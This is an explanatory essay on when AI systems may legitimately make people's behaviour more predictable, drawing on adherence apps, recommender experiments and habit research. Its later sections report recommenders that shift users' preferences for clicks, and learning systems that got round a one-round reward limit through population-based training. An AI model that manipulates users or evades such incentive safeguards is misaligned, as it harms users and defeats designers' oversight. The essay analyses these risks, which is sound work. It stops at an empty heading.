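# When making human behaviour more predictable is a legitimate goal for AI systems

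## What it means to make a person's behaviour more predictable

The predictability of a person's behaviour is how well a given observer, with given information, can forecast what that person will do. Some AI systems increase it on purpose. A phone app that reminds a patient to take a daily pill succeeds when the patient takes it every day, and anyone who knows the patient can then forecast tomorrow's dose with some confidence. Other systems may increase it as a side effect. A recommendation feed that keeps offering a user more of what she last clicked can narrow the range of things she clicks on, which makes her next click easier to guess. Most people would be glad for the patient and a little uneasy about the user, although both have become more predictable in much the same way. The question is when an AI system may legitimately aim at or cause such a change.

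Both cases have real counterparts. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports a trial called REINFORCE, in which a learning program personalised text messages to patients with diabetes while electronic pill bottles recorded their adherence, meaning the extent to which they took the treatment as agreed with a clinician. For the feed, Spotify ran an experiment in 2019 on 852,937 paying subscribers who had never streamed a podcast. Some saw ten podcasts that a neural network had picked from their music history, and the rest saw ten that were popular with people of their age, gender and country. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports that the personalised list raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Among those who streamed any podcasts, each person's variety of podcast categories was 11.5%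 lower with the personalised list. The researchers do not treat this difference as an effect of personalisation on individuals, because the extra streams came from people who would otherwise have streamed no podcasts, so the listeners in the two groups were not alike. The subscribers also had no earlier podcast listening that personalisation could have narrowed.

### A worked example

The Spotify researchers measured variety by entropy, which puts a number on uncertainty. Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, give the standard definition. For an event with two outcomes, one of which has probability p, it comes to

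H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a person takes a pill on half of all days, at random, her behaviour has an entropy of 1 bit a day, the same as a fair coin. If an app raises this to 90% of days, and the missed days are still random, a taken dose becomes less surprising (0.15 bit) and a missed one more surprising (3.32 bits). Weighting each by how often it happens gives an entropy of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bit a day. An observer who always guesses "taken" is now right on 90% of days instead of 50%.

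Entropy falls by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0.47, when a user's clicks move from an even split between cooking and football to 90% football. It also falls by that amount when a patient goes from taking half their doses to skipping 90% of them, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. A designer who rewarded an app only for lower entropy would therefore reward it equally whether patients nearly always took their medicine or nearly always skipped it.

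Nobody can tell from the number alone whether a change is good, because the formula contains only probabilities. Judging the change requires knowing which outcome became likely, whom it serves and how it came about.

Entropy figures from real logs can also make light users look predictable simply because there is so little data on them. Somebody who has opened five articles cannot have touched ten categories. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) reports this problem in six months of logs from a news app. Users' clicks looked much narrower than the articles the app had recommended to them. When Park randomly cut each user's recommendations down to match their number of clicks, the gap shrank, but among the 251 users with enough data, clicks were still more concentrated than the recommendations.

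### Predictable to whom

Suppose a patient takes a pill every weekday and never at weekends. An observer who has only a count of missed doses faces 0.86 bits of uncertainty a day about whether the patient will take the pill, but one who also has a calendar faces none. The uncertainty that remains once an observer knows some further fact is called the conditional entropy. Crutchfield and Feldman argue more generally that any regularity an observer misses is measured as randomness.

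Data help an observer predict behaviour only if the observer can use them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. In principle the messages contain the opponent's plans, but an observer who lacks the computing power to break the cipher can predict nothing from them. The paper therefore defines uncertainty relative to the set of models the observer can run.

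A person can become more predictable to an app without changing what she does, because the app now has access to her calendar or runs a better model. That may well be a privacy problem, but her behaviour is the same. To find out whether a system has made someone's behaviour more predictable, one has to hold the observer's data and model fixed and compare the behaviour before and after. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* (Zhang, Vanschoren and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the data matter. It reports two small studies that tracked toothbrushing with motion sensors. A model built on the record of past brushing predicted later brushing with 68.6% accuracy in one study and 76.1% in the other. It was more accurate than a model that predicted the same brushing from people's own answers about their attitudes and habits.

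Some researchers define predictability without reference to any observer. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the upper limit of prediction accuracy, which places a system somewhere between complete regularity and complete randomness. *Entropy and the Predictability of Online Life* (2013) applies such a limit to people's online behaviour using Fano's inequality, a theorem that converts entropy into the best accuracy anyone could reach. For two outcomes and 0.47 bits of entropy, the limit is 90%, which agrees with the pill example. This kind of limit is useful for judging forecasting methods, but less useful for judging what has changed for a person, because her doctor, her family and an advertiser all hold different records of her, and it matters which of them can now predict what she will do.

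A person's behaviour can be predictable to one observer and not to another, and the person herself is one of the observers. A patient who decides each evening whether to take her tablets, based on how ill they have made her feel, may know what she will do at nine o'clock when her medication app cannot predict it. Software can also predict behaviour that the person does not expect. *Digital Behaviour Change Interventions to Break and Form Habits* (Pinder, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) points out that people tend to be unaware of the associations that trigger their habits. Software that logs time and place may therefore forecast an hour of scrolling at midnight that the phone's owner would have denied at dinner. Being able to predict one's own behaviour is mostly useful, because plans depend on it. Other people can benefit too, as when a carer who knows that a patient will take her morning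 dose can stop checking. Whether a person benefits from being predictable to a company's system depends on what the company does with the forecast. It might send her a reminder on a day she would have forgotten her tablets, or it might find the hour when she is least able to refuse a purchase.

A person whose choices are varied may still be easy to predict. In 2025 Netflix withheld 60 days of improvements to its recommendations from some of about 8.5 million subscribers and compared them with the rest. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked at Netflix at the time, report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that the improvements raised the number of different titles a person played by 1.2%. This counts against the idea that better recommendations must narrow what people watch. But the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title also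 rose, by 0.5%. Because Netflix knows what it put on the home page, it may have found these subscribers' choices slightly easier to predict.

### Regularity, habit, compliance and control

People often use several related words to mean predictability. One is regularity, which is a pattern in the behaviour itself, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A patient who skips treatment every weekend is regular even if her doctor thinks she is erratic.

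A habit is a learned link between a context and an action, so that the context prompts the action with little thought. Pinder and colleagues stress that the habit is the link in memory, not the behaviour that results from it. Someone can take 90% of her pills without having a habit, only because her phone reminds her at eight. Zhang and colleagues want software to distinguish behaviour that comes from habit from behaviour that depends on reminders, partly so that it can stop the reminders once the habit is strong enough to sustain the behaviour without them.

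Predictability is different from compliance, which means doing what somebody else has asked. A patient who skips nine doses in ten is predictable but does not comply. A courier who goes wherever the dispatcher sends him complies completely, but a stranger could not guess his next street.

Control is the hardest concept to keep separate from predictability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to choose goals that are achievable but not certain to come about anyway, and then to meet them reliably. A pharmacist may be certain that a patient will skip her weekend pills and have no power to change that, which is prediction without control. A device that caps a car's speed controls the speed without predicting where the driver is going. By this definition, a patient who decides to take her pill daily, and then does, gains control over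 her own life as she becomes more predictable. The football reader may have set no goal, and if anyone in that case chose a goal and met it, it was probably the operator of the feed.

### How a learning system changes behaviour

A prompt is a message or signal that a system sends to bring about an action, such as the buzz at eight. The simplest apps send it at a fixed time. A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a health programme that uses current data to decide when to send support and which kind. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* gives the example of a study on giving up smoking. Every two hours of the waking day, the programme reaches a decision point. It applies a decision rule, made of if-then statements, to the participant's own report of stress, and then suggests a low-effort technique for self-regulation, suggests a more demanding one, or sends nothing. The short-term aim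 is for the participant to use such a technique within the hour, and the long-term aim is seven days in a row without smoking by week 12.

Good decision rules are hard to design by hand, and according to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, designers increasingly rely on AI methods to set them. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions raise its reward. The reward is a number the designers choose, for instance 1 for each day the pill bottle opens and 0 for each day it stays shut. The system tries different messages, records the reward that follows each, and shifts towards those that did well, while still occasionally trying others in case something has changed.

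*The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* (2014) describes a simulation in which some patients forgot their pills, others feared side effects, and a text message helped only if it addressed the right obstacle. A reinforcement-learning program identified each patient's obstacle, even when the patient reported it wrongly, and improved adherence by 5 to 14 percentage points over existing approaches. It could also detect when patients burned out from too many messages. The researchers assumed that well-matched texts work, so the result shows how well the program can find the right message, but not how many more pills real patients would take.

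The method does not depend on what the reward counts. If the reward counts clicks instead of bottle openings, the same procedure will shift towards whatever gets clicks. When the reward runs over weeks or months, changing the person can become a way to raise it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders trained on such long horizons have an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

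### End, means or by-product

A pill-reminder app makes its user's behaviour more predictable mainly as a side effect. The patient wants the drug to work, which requires regular doses, and regular doses are easy to forecast. If a drug worked best when taken at irregular intervals, a good app would make its user's behaviour harder to predict.

Predictability is less often an end in itself. Driving on one side of the road comes close, since it hardly matters which side people choose as long as everyone can count on it. Even there, the purpose is to avoid crashes. A more troubling candidate is a system optimised for accurate forecasts. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. For the firm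 that runs it, the forecasts are a means to revenue.

People can also become more predictable without anyone intending it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave 201 people the same choice five times. One box held a dollar, and the other held either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the uncertain one. Naito and Shirado told them that an AI had filled the uncertain box only if it predicted they would take that box alone. In fact the predictions were fixed. One group always got "both boxes" and the other always got "one box". The predictions' accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, because people in the "both boxes" group increasingly took both. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Taking both was also sensible, since people in that group could see after each round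 that the uncertain box had been empty. Someone looking only at the accuracy figures would have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

The questions to ask depend on which of these roles predictability plays. When it is a means, most of the argument is about the goal it serves and whether another route would reach that goal with less steering. By-products raise a different problem, because if nobody set out to make users more predictable, probably nobody asked them whether they minded.

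### Capture

Capture means shaping a person's behaviour into a pattern that mainly serves the system or its operator, and that the person either would not endorse if informed or cannot easily leave. Endorsement here means informed approval of both the goal and the means used to reach it. A user who is content with her feed but could not leave it if she tried would count as captured if the pattern mainly served the company. The football reader may not be captured, since she may have discovered that she likes football.

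This working definition is narrower in one respect than the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen uses the term for cases where a person with rich or still unformed values meets a simplified version of them, often a metric, which then comes to dominate her reasoning. One example is a couple who skipped the opera on holiday because it would not add to their Fitbit step counts. Such cases count even if people enter them knowingly and willingly and nobody else profits. Value capture does not include the controlled use of a proxy, as when a walker aims at 10,000 steps, asks after a few months whether she feels any better, and drops the target if she does not. A patient can keep the same habit of review with a pill app, letting it handle the daily reminders while she decides whether to go on.

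"Cannot easily leave" looks like the easiest part of the definition to measure, and at least one attempt exists. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied a metric called Barrier-to-Exit to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It adds up a user's ratings in a category, weighted by how well each book fits the category, between a period of unusually strong interest and one of unusually weak interest. A larger sum supposedly means that the user needed more effort to signal a change of taste. Rystrøm found that the barrier grew over the two decades. But the metric can be calculated only for people who did change, about 50,000 of some 15 million raters, so it leaves out anyone who was unable to. A reader who enjoyed thrillers for years before tiring of them would also score high, even if Amazon had done nothing to prolong that interest.

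## Habit measured as predictability

Habit is probably the most common reason people find a pattern of behaviour hard to break, and many designers of health apps hope to create it. Psychologists have mostly measured habits by asking people about them. A newer method measures how well a statistical model can forecast each person's behaviour, treating predictability as the measure of habit rather than just one of its effects.

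### From goals to cues

Most habits begin as actions with a purpose. A patient starting a new tablet takes it because she wants the drug to work, and at first she has to remember it. If she takes it after breakfast every day, finishing breakfast gradually becomes a cue, a feature of the situation that sets off the action. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, describe this change in terms from research on animal learning. The animal or person first learns a link between a stimulus, a response and the outcome that rewards the response. After enough repetition in a stable setting, the stimulus prompts the response by itself, and the outcome matters less. For example, people who often snack in the same place come to eat because they are there and not because they want food.

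In *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024) add that a cue triggers only an impulse to act, which competes with other impulses. Someone who habitually checks her phone when it buzzes, but is trying to cut down, feels both impulses and acts on whichever is stronger at that moment. They also distinguish starting an action from carrying it out. A person may think about whether to shower and then wash on autopilot, or head for the shower without thinking and then pay attention to washing. How often someone takes a pill depends on the habit of starting, so even a treatment that takes attention to carry out could become habitual in the sense that matters for adherence.

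Psychologists use the word automaticity for the degree to which a person starts an action without deliberation. It covers four features: the person is barely aware of what prompts the action, forms no intention, spends little mental effort and finds it hard to stop. An action can be automatic without having all four, which makes automaticity awkward to measure.

### Asking people about their habits

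Researchers usually measure habit with the Self-Report Habit Index, 12 statements about a behaviour, such as "I do without thinking", which people rate on a seven-point scale. Buyalskaya and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies of health habits, 88% of which used the index. Another 12% used a measure that combines how often people say they do something with how stable they say the setting is.

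Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, used the index to follow habits as they developed. They recruited 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students. Each chose a healthy action that they did not already do, such as eating fruit with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner, and tried to do it every day for 12 weeks in response to the same daily event. Of these, 82 supplied enough data. Lally and colleagues took seven of the 12 statements to make an automaticity score from 0 to 42, and fitted a curve to each person's scores:

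y = a − b e^(−cx)

Here x is the day of the study and y is the automaticity score. The plateau is a, the distance from the starting score up to the plateau is b, and c sets how fast the person approaches the plateau. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, because early repetitions add more automaticity than later ones. Lally and colleagues counted the habit as formed on the day the curve reaches 95% of the plateau, which is ln(20b/a)/c. A person with a starting score of 5, a plateau of 40 and a c of 0.04 reaches that point on about day 72. If c is 0.02, she reaches it on about day 143, two months after the study ended.

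The median was 66 days, and individual estimates ran from 18 to 254. The study lasted only 84 days, so the longer estimates are extrapolations. *The Shape of Habits*, which reports an attempt to repeat the study at several centres, notes that the 66-day figure comes from only 39 people. The curve did not fit well for the other 43. The software found no solution for 12 of them, and eight showed no rise at all. Sixteen had scores that strayed too far from the curve, four levelled off too low to count as having a habit, and three had plateaus that were impossibly high. People with a good fit had mostly repeated the action consistently. The figure therefore describes how long a habit took among people for whom the process went roughly as expected, and an app designer cannot use it to decide how long to wait for everybody else. Missing a single day made no material difference, which is more encouraging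 for patients.

All of this relies on self-reports. Katy Milkman, one of Buyalskaya's co-authors, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *What Machine Learning Reveals About Forming a Healthy Habit* that these are notoriously inaccurate for things like dieting, smoking and working out, where people may not want to face the truth. Buyalskaya and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 studies in which people's estimates of their digital media use correlated only moderately (0.38) with their logged use. In the habit index's defence, its questions are about symptoms, such as acting without thinking, so people don't need to know what causes their behaviour. In one study where people thought aloud as they filled it in, only 10% of responses revealed problems.

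### A forecast for each person

If a habit ties an action to a context, an observer who knows the context should be able to forecast the action, and to do so more accurately as the habit grows. Buyalskaya and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023). They used over 12 million observations of attendance at 24 Hour Fitness, an American gym chain, and over 40 million observations of handwashing in hospitals, where radio badges recorded whether staff washed their hands when they entered or left a patient's room. Buyalskaya's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Drivers of Repeated Behaviors in Field Data* (2021), describes an earlier version of the analysis in detail, covering 30,110 gym members and 3,124 hospital workers.

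Each person gets her own model. For a gym member, the model receives a list of facts about each day, including the day of the week, the month, the number of days since her last visit and the number of visits in the past week. It turns them into a probability that she will go:

P(visit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + βₖsₖ)))

Each s is one of these facts, and each β is its weight. An ordinary regression would choose the weights that best fit her past visits, but with some two dozen facts it would also fit coincidences, such as a run of visits that happened to fall in April. The researchers therefore used LASSO ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator") regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A weight differs from zero only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so many weights drop to exactly zero, leaving a shorter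 list of useful predictors.

The researchers trained each model on about 85% of a person's days and tested it on the rest. They scored it by AUC, or "area under the curve". For gym visits, this is the probability that the model rated a visit as more likely on a randomly chosen day when the person went than on a randomly chosen day when they did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the thesis, the average AUC on the test days was 0.77 for the gym and 0.78 for handwashing.

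AUC can differ sharply from the measures of predictability in the pill example above. The patient who takes 90% of her pills and misses the rest at random has an AUC of only 0.5, because nothing about a day helps predict whether she will miss her pill. The patient who skips only weekends has an AUC of 1 for any model that includes the day of the week. AUC therefore measures how well the context separates the days when a person acts from the days when they don't, and how often they act hardly matters. Buyalskaya shows the attendance of two gym members in March 2018, one with ten visits and an AUC of about 0.95, the other with nine visits and an AUC of about 0.55.

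AUC can't be computed for a patient who never misses a dose, because there is no missed day to compare with the others. LASSO also performs poorly when one outcome is rare. Buyalskaya and colleagues therefore left out people who went to the gym on more than 90% of days or fewer than 5%, and hospital workers who washed their hands at more than 80% of opportunities or fewer than 20%. These exclusions removed some of the most regular people in the data. An adherence app that succeeded completely would make its users too regular for this method to measure.

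The useful predictors varied from person to person. For 76% of gym members, a visit became less likely the longer they had stayed away. Monday raised the chance of a visit for 57% and lowered it for 11%, while Saturday raised it for 36% and lowered it for 29%. In the hospitals, every worker's rate of hand washing in the previous shift predicted washing in the current one. Most workers were also less likely to wash on entering a room than on leaving it, and more likely to wash in rooms where their colleagues did.

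### Months for the gym, weeks for handwashing

To date a habit, the researchers fitted each gym member's model to her first two weeks of data, then her first four, then her first six, and so on. This gave a series of AUC scores, A(t), each of which averages over the whole period up to time t. They assumed that a current level of predictability, D(t), lay behind the average and followed the same kind of curve that Lally and colleagues had used:

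A(t) = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ D(s) ds, with D(t) = a − b e^(−ct)

A habit again counts as formed when D reaches 95% of its plateau. In the thesis, the median time to reach that point was 211 days for the gym and 14 shifts for handwashing. Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*, a news release on the published study, gives averages of about six months for the gym and a few weeks for handwashing. Colin Camerer, another of the researchers, says in the release that the popular figure of 21 days was not based on any science.

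The contrast between months and weeks seems solid, but the exact durations are not. When Buyalskaya lowered the threshold from 95% of the plateau to 90%, the estimate for gym members fell to 127 days, and at 98% it rose to 321. The curve fitted well for only 45% of gym members and 33% of hospital workers. The data for about a quarter of gym members followed a straight line instead, which she takes to mean that these members never became predictable.

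The handwashing figure also depends on the assumption that all hospital staff had to build the habit again when the badges arrived, even though they had washed their hands for years. If some workers kept their old habit, the few weeks may partly measure how long they took to get used to the monitoring.

The observer's data also grow over time. A model trained on a year of a gym member's visits will usually forecast better than one trained on two weeks, even if she behaves the same way throughout. Some of the rise in predictability may therefore come from the model's learning rather than from her forming a habit.

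Handwashing became predictable sooner than gym-going, but it seems to have taken more repetitions. The gym members whose curves fitted well went on about 18% of days, so 211 days comes to roughly 40 visits. The hospital workers whose curves fitted well entered about 27 patient rooms a shift, could wash on the way in and on the way out, and took a little under half of those chances. Over 14 shifts that is well over 300 washes. These are rough sums made from averages, but they suggest that handwashing became predictable sooner largely because it happens so often. Neither figure is an obvious guide to how long a once-a-day pill would take to become a predictable habit.

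### When the reasons change

The classic test of a habit is whether it persists after the reward loses its value. In the original experiments, which Buyalskaya and colleagues describe, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets, which the experimenters then made mildly poisonous. Rats with long training kept pressing. In a human version, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but they ate less of it in a meeting room or when they had to use their non-dominant hand. Other attempts to find the effect in people have often failed, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that it does not reliably carry over from animals to everyday human life.

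The gym data allowed a much larger test. Some members had joined Step Up, a four-week programme that ran between April 2018 and January 2019, according to Inverse's *Habit Forming*. Researchers were comparing dozens of ways to get people to exercise. Carnegie Mellon University describes reminders and payments of $0.11 to $1.79 towards an Amazon gift card for visiting the gym or for related steps such as answering text messages. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* reports that the more predictable a member was, the less she responded to the programme, as one would expect if habit makes people less sensitive to rewards.

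However, this compares different people, and predictable people may differ in other ways. A parent who is free only on Tuesday and Thursday evenings is easy to forecast and also cannot add a Wednesday visit for $1.79. Her timetable would explain both facts even if she had formed no habit.

A better test would follow the same person before and after her habit formed, and the researchers tried that too. Buyalskaya used unusual weather as a change in the reward for going to the gym, because a sudden cold spell or a fine day alters how attractive the trip is. For handwashing she used the last room of a shift, when clean hands may matter less because no patient comes next. People initially seemed to react less to these changes after their habit formed, but she found the same decline when she replaced the weather with a random variable. The periods before and after the habit formed differ in length,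 which can distort LASSO weights. After allowing for this, she found no difference between the real variables and the random ones. The 2023 supplement also reports no evidence of insensitivity from such tests.

The failure is not decisive, since weather is a crude stand-in for a change in reward. Rain makes the trip to the gym worse, but it also makes running outdoors worse. Still, the more direct test found no effect and the positive result has other possible explanations, so the evidence that habit itself weakened these gymgoers' response is suggestive at best.

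If the effect is real, it can help or harm people. Gardner and colleagues cite research in which people who intended to use sunscreen were more likely to do so if it was already a habit. The habit keeps them using it when they are distracted or less motivated. A patient who habitually takes her tablet after breakfast is protected in the same way. But if her doctor tells her to stop taking it, or to take it in the evening because it now interacts with another drug, the habit will keep prompting her at breakfast. Gymgoers who ignored an offer of $1.79 lost very little, but a patient who was equally slow to respond to a new side effect could be seriously harmed. An app that builds a medication habit should therefore also be able to help interrupt it.

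### How much habit explains

Gardner and colleagues think that people who design behaviour-change programmes expect too much of habit. In their view, habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting change. People can keep up a new behaviour because they have come to like it or are satisfied with their decision to change, and an unbroken run of good behaviour does not prove that habit is the cause. A habit can also fail to sustain a behaviour if the cue disappears, as when someone moves house, or if the person firmly decides to do something else.

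To test whether habit overrides intention, a study has to set a habit against an intention to do otherwise. Many studies that seem to show habit winning instead compared strong habits with weak intentions to do the same thing. Someone with only a weak intention to spend money, for example, may have no intention to save it. Laboratory experiments do set habits against contrary intentions, but typically with tasks such as pressing keys under time pressure, which leave people little chance to stop themselves. A smoker has more chances, because she can stop before reaching for the packet or before lighting the cigarette. A contrary intention predicts behaviour better than habit does when people are able to restrain themselves, but habit predicts it better when they are tired or distracted.

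If this is right, habit alone is a weak form of capture. A person who sincerely wants to give up a habitual app will probably manage it in time, although she may slip on bad evenings. The argument is less reassuring for people with lasting difficulty controlling their behaviour, and a company could make quitting harder by timing its notifications for those evenings. Old habits can also return. After temporary road closures, some drivers quickly went back to their cars, and Gardner and colleagues suggest that dormant associations in memory can explain such relapses. The same mechanism might help a patient who resumes a treatment after a break, though they present that kind of benefit as an untested prediction.

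Research on stable contexts supports the basic theory, with caveats. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people who did something often and in a stable context rated it as more automatic, and this held for exercise, handwashing, smoking and taking medication. These are correlations between self-reports, so they cannot establish that a stable context creates the habit. *Creating Exercise Habits* notes that earlier programmes to encourage routines also included much else, such as general lifestyle advice, so it is hard to attribute their results to the routine. A change of context can also alter more than the cues. Buyalskaya and colleagues mention that turnout fell in Los Angeles when officials merged polling places, and that extra absentee votes only partly made up for it. The merger removed a familiar cue, but it also meant that some voters had further to travel.

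The details of the context may matter less than its stability. *Time to Form a Habit*, a systematic review of health habits, describes one study that found no significant difference between linking a habit to a clock time and linking it to a routine such as breakfast. The review also reports stronger habits when people had chosen the behaviour themselves, so designers have a practical as well as an ethical reason to ask users what they want. For people whose days are too unpredictable to provide a stable context, Gardner and colleagues recommend looking for ways to sustain a behaviour without relying on habit. Reminders may help with this, although they can also interfere with habit formation.

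### What AUC misses

A person can have a high AUC without having a habit. Suppose a gym member tosses a coin each morning for a year to decide whether to go, then stays away for a second year while still paying. She has no gym habit, but her AUC would be about 0.83, higher than the average for the real gymgoers. A third of the days she doesn't go fall in the first year, when the model does no better than chance. The other two thirds fall in the second year, when the long gap since her last visit makes her absence easy to predict. Her AUC is therefore about ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 1. Time since the last visit was also the most important predictor in the real data, so some of the measured predictability may come from distinguishing periods when people were using their memberships from periods when they had given up.

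Like entropy, AUC does not depend on which outcome is desirable. The researchers acknowledge that their method also cannot measure automaticity, because neither data set records what people were thinking. A strong predictor is not necessarily a cue, either. When two facts about a day are closely related, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the other, and small changes in the data can decide which. Buyalskaya and colleagues warn that the weights come without standard errors, so there is no statistical test of whether Monday matters more to one person than to another. In toothbrushing research by Zhang and colleagues, a model that calculated the strength of each person's habit predicted the next day's brushing no better than simple summaries of past brushing did, which suggests that good forecasts do not require a theory of habit and are poor evidence that a habit exists.

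One remedy is to measure behaviour and automaticity together. *Multicomponent Behavior Change Technique Intervention for Caregivers of People With Alzheimer Disease*, a trial protocol, describes a plan to do this with people trying to build a walking habit. The trial will test whether those who form the habit, judged by their behaviour, also report that walking has become more automatic.

Even together, the two measures would not show whether people want the behaviour. The gym members had chosen to join and decided when to go, while the hospital workers washed their hands under a new requirement to wear badges that recorded every lapse. Some of the workers no doubt approved of the monitoring and others resented it, but their average AUC was almost the same as the gym members'.

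## Why a system may gain from predictable users

Buyalskaya and colleagues forecast people's behaviour to study it. A company that runs a feed can earn money from the same kind of forecast. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that software built to earn that money will learn to make people easier to forecast.

### Russell's argument

Most people would assume that a feed gets the most clicks by showing users what they like. Russell's book *Human Compatible* denies this, in a passage quoted by zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*. According to Russell, the best method is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views are one example, because it is easier to tell which items they will click on. The argument rests on four premises:

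- The system's reward is the number of clicks it collects over some period, however it collects them.
- What the system shows a person today affects what she clicks on later.
- Some people bring in more clicks than others because the system can tell more reliably what they will click on.
- The system can discover which items turn a less predictable person into a more predictable one, and the extra clicks later outweigh any clicks it loses by showing them.

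If all four hold, the system will collect more clicks by changing people than by serving them as they are, and trial and error will tend to lead it to change them. Nobody at the company has to intend this. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell adds that a feed has hundreds of chances a day to nudge each user, so small effects can add up to a large change in the user's opinions.

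The premise that content changes people is hard to deny, and Russell doesn't think such change is always bad. Reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, and people don't want to keep the preferences they had as newborns. The premises about predictable people and about what the system can discover are more doubtful.

### A toy case

Suppose a user clicks on 0.5 items per round, on average, when a feed serves her present mix of tastes. The feed could instead show her material that narrows her interests to a single subject. She clicks less while this is going on, only 0.3 items in that round, but 0.9 in every round afterwards. Narrowing her therefore costs 0.2 clicks now and gains 0.4 in each later round. If the system's reward covers H rounds, the net gain is

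G(H) = −0.2 + 0.4(H − 1)

With one round, the gain is −0.2 clicks, so the system never narrows her. With two rounds it is +0.2, and with ten it is 3.4, on top of the 5 clicks she would have made anyway. Only the number of rounds in the reward differs between these cases.

Many learning systems also discount later rewards, but they can still gain from narrowing a user's choices. A system that gives each round half the weight of the one before, over an unlimited number of rounds, would still narrow her choices, because the later gains are worth 0.4 clicks in total and it loses only 0.2.

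Uncertainty about the effect matters more. If the narrowing material works on only one user in ten but loses 0.2 clicks with every user, the expected gain over H rounds is −0.2 + 0.04(H − 1), so the system needs at least seven rounds for a net gain. It also has to detect an effect of 0.04 clicks per round amid other day-to-day variation in clicks.

### More clicks or more predictability

The toy case is about clicks, and says nothing yet about predictability. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2022 paper on preference shifts came up earlier, used a standard formula for choice that connects the two. When items are equally common in the feed, the probability that a user picks one of them is proportional to

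e^(βv)

where v is how much she values the item and β is how consistently she acts on her values. Take two items, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0. If β is 1, she picks the better item 73% of the time. If β is 4, she picks it 98% of the time. Her tastes are the same in both cases, but the average value of her choices rises from 0.73 to 0.98 and their entropy falls from 0.84 bits to 0.13. A system whose reward is that average value gains from making her more consistent.

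But a user who clicks more isn't always easier to predict. A user who used to click on one item in ten, at random, and now clicks on one in two is five times as valuable to a system that counts clicks, but she is harder to predict because each decision is now as uncertain as a coin toss. In the interview Russell describes the changed users as "more susceptible", which is a safer claim than that they are more predictable. A system rewarded for clicks gains from predictable users only where predictability brings in clicks, whereas a system rewarded for accurate forecasts gains from them directly.

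### Systems that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts from a reward for accuracy. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a device warns a driver of an imminent crash and the driver avoids it, which makes the device's prediction false.

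Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learning system will act on. In the toy case, the later clicks exist whether or not the system's reward includes them. One safeguard is to leave them out of the reward, so that the system optimises only for the current round. They tested how reliable this is with a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. They set the program to maximise its score in the current round only, so it should never cooperate.

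The basic version behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and, at intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs often cooperated, although nobody had changed the reward. Copies that had cooperated earlier were now benefiting from it, so they scored well and were duplicated. Cooperation appeared even when the replacement took place after every round.

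Q-learning, another common method, sometimes failed without any such selection, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last move, so cooperative moves tended to immediately follow other cooperative moves and coincide with good scores.

In the toy case, then, a system that really does maximise one round's clicks will not narrow the user, but setting the reward to one round may not produce such a system. A company could similarly be selecting for long-term effects if it runs several versions of its feed for months and keeps the one with the best engagement.

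Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that showing a topic at the top of the page always increases a reader's interest in it, and that readers who dislike the top article visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. This happened only among recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate. After a few hundred rounds, the audience typically consisted of one type of reader. This was partly because the site lost readers, so a site can end up with a predictable audience without changing anyone's interests.

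The proposed remedy was to rotate the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that if one program changed its users, the next program would get any later benefit. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

### Estimating the shift in advance

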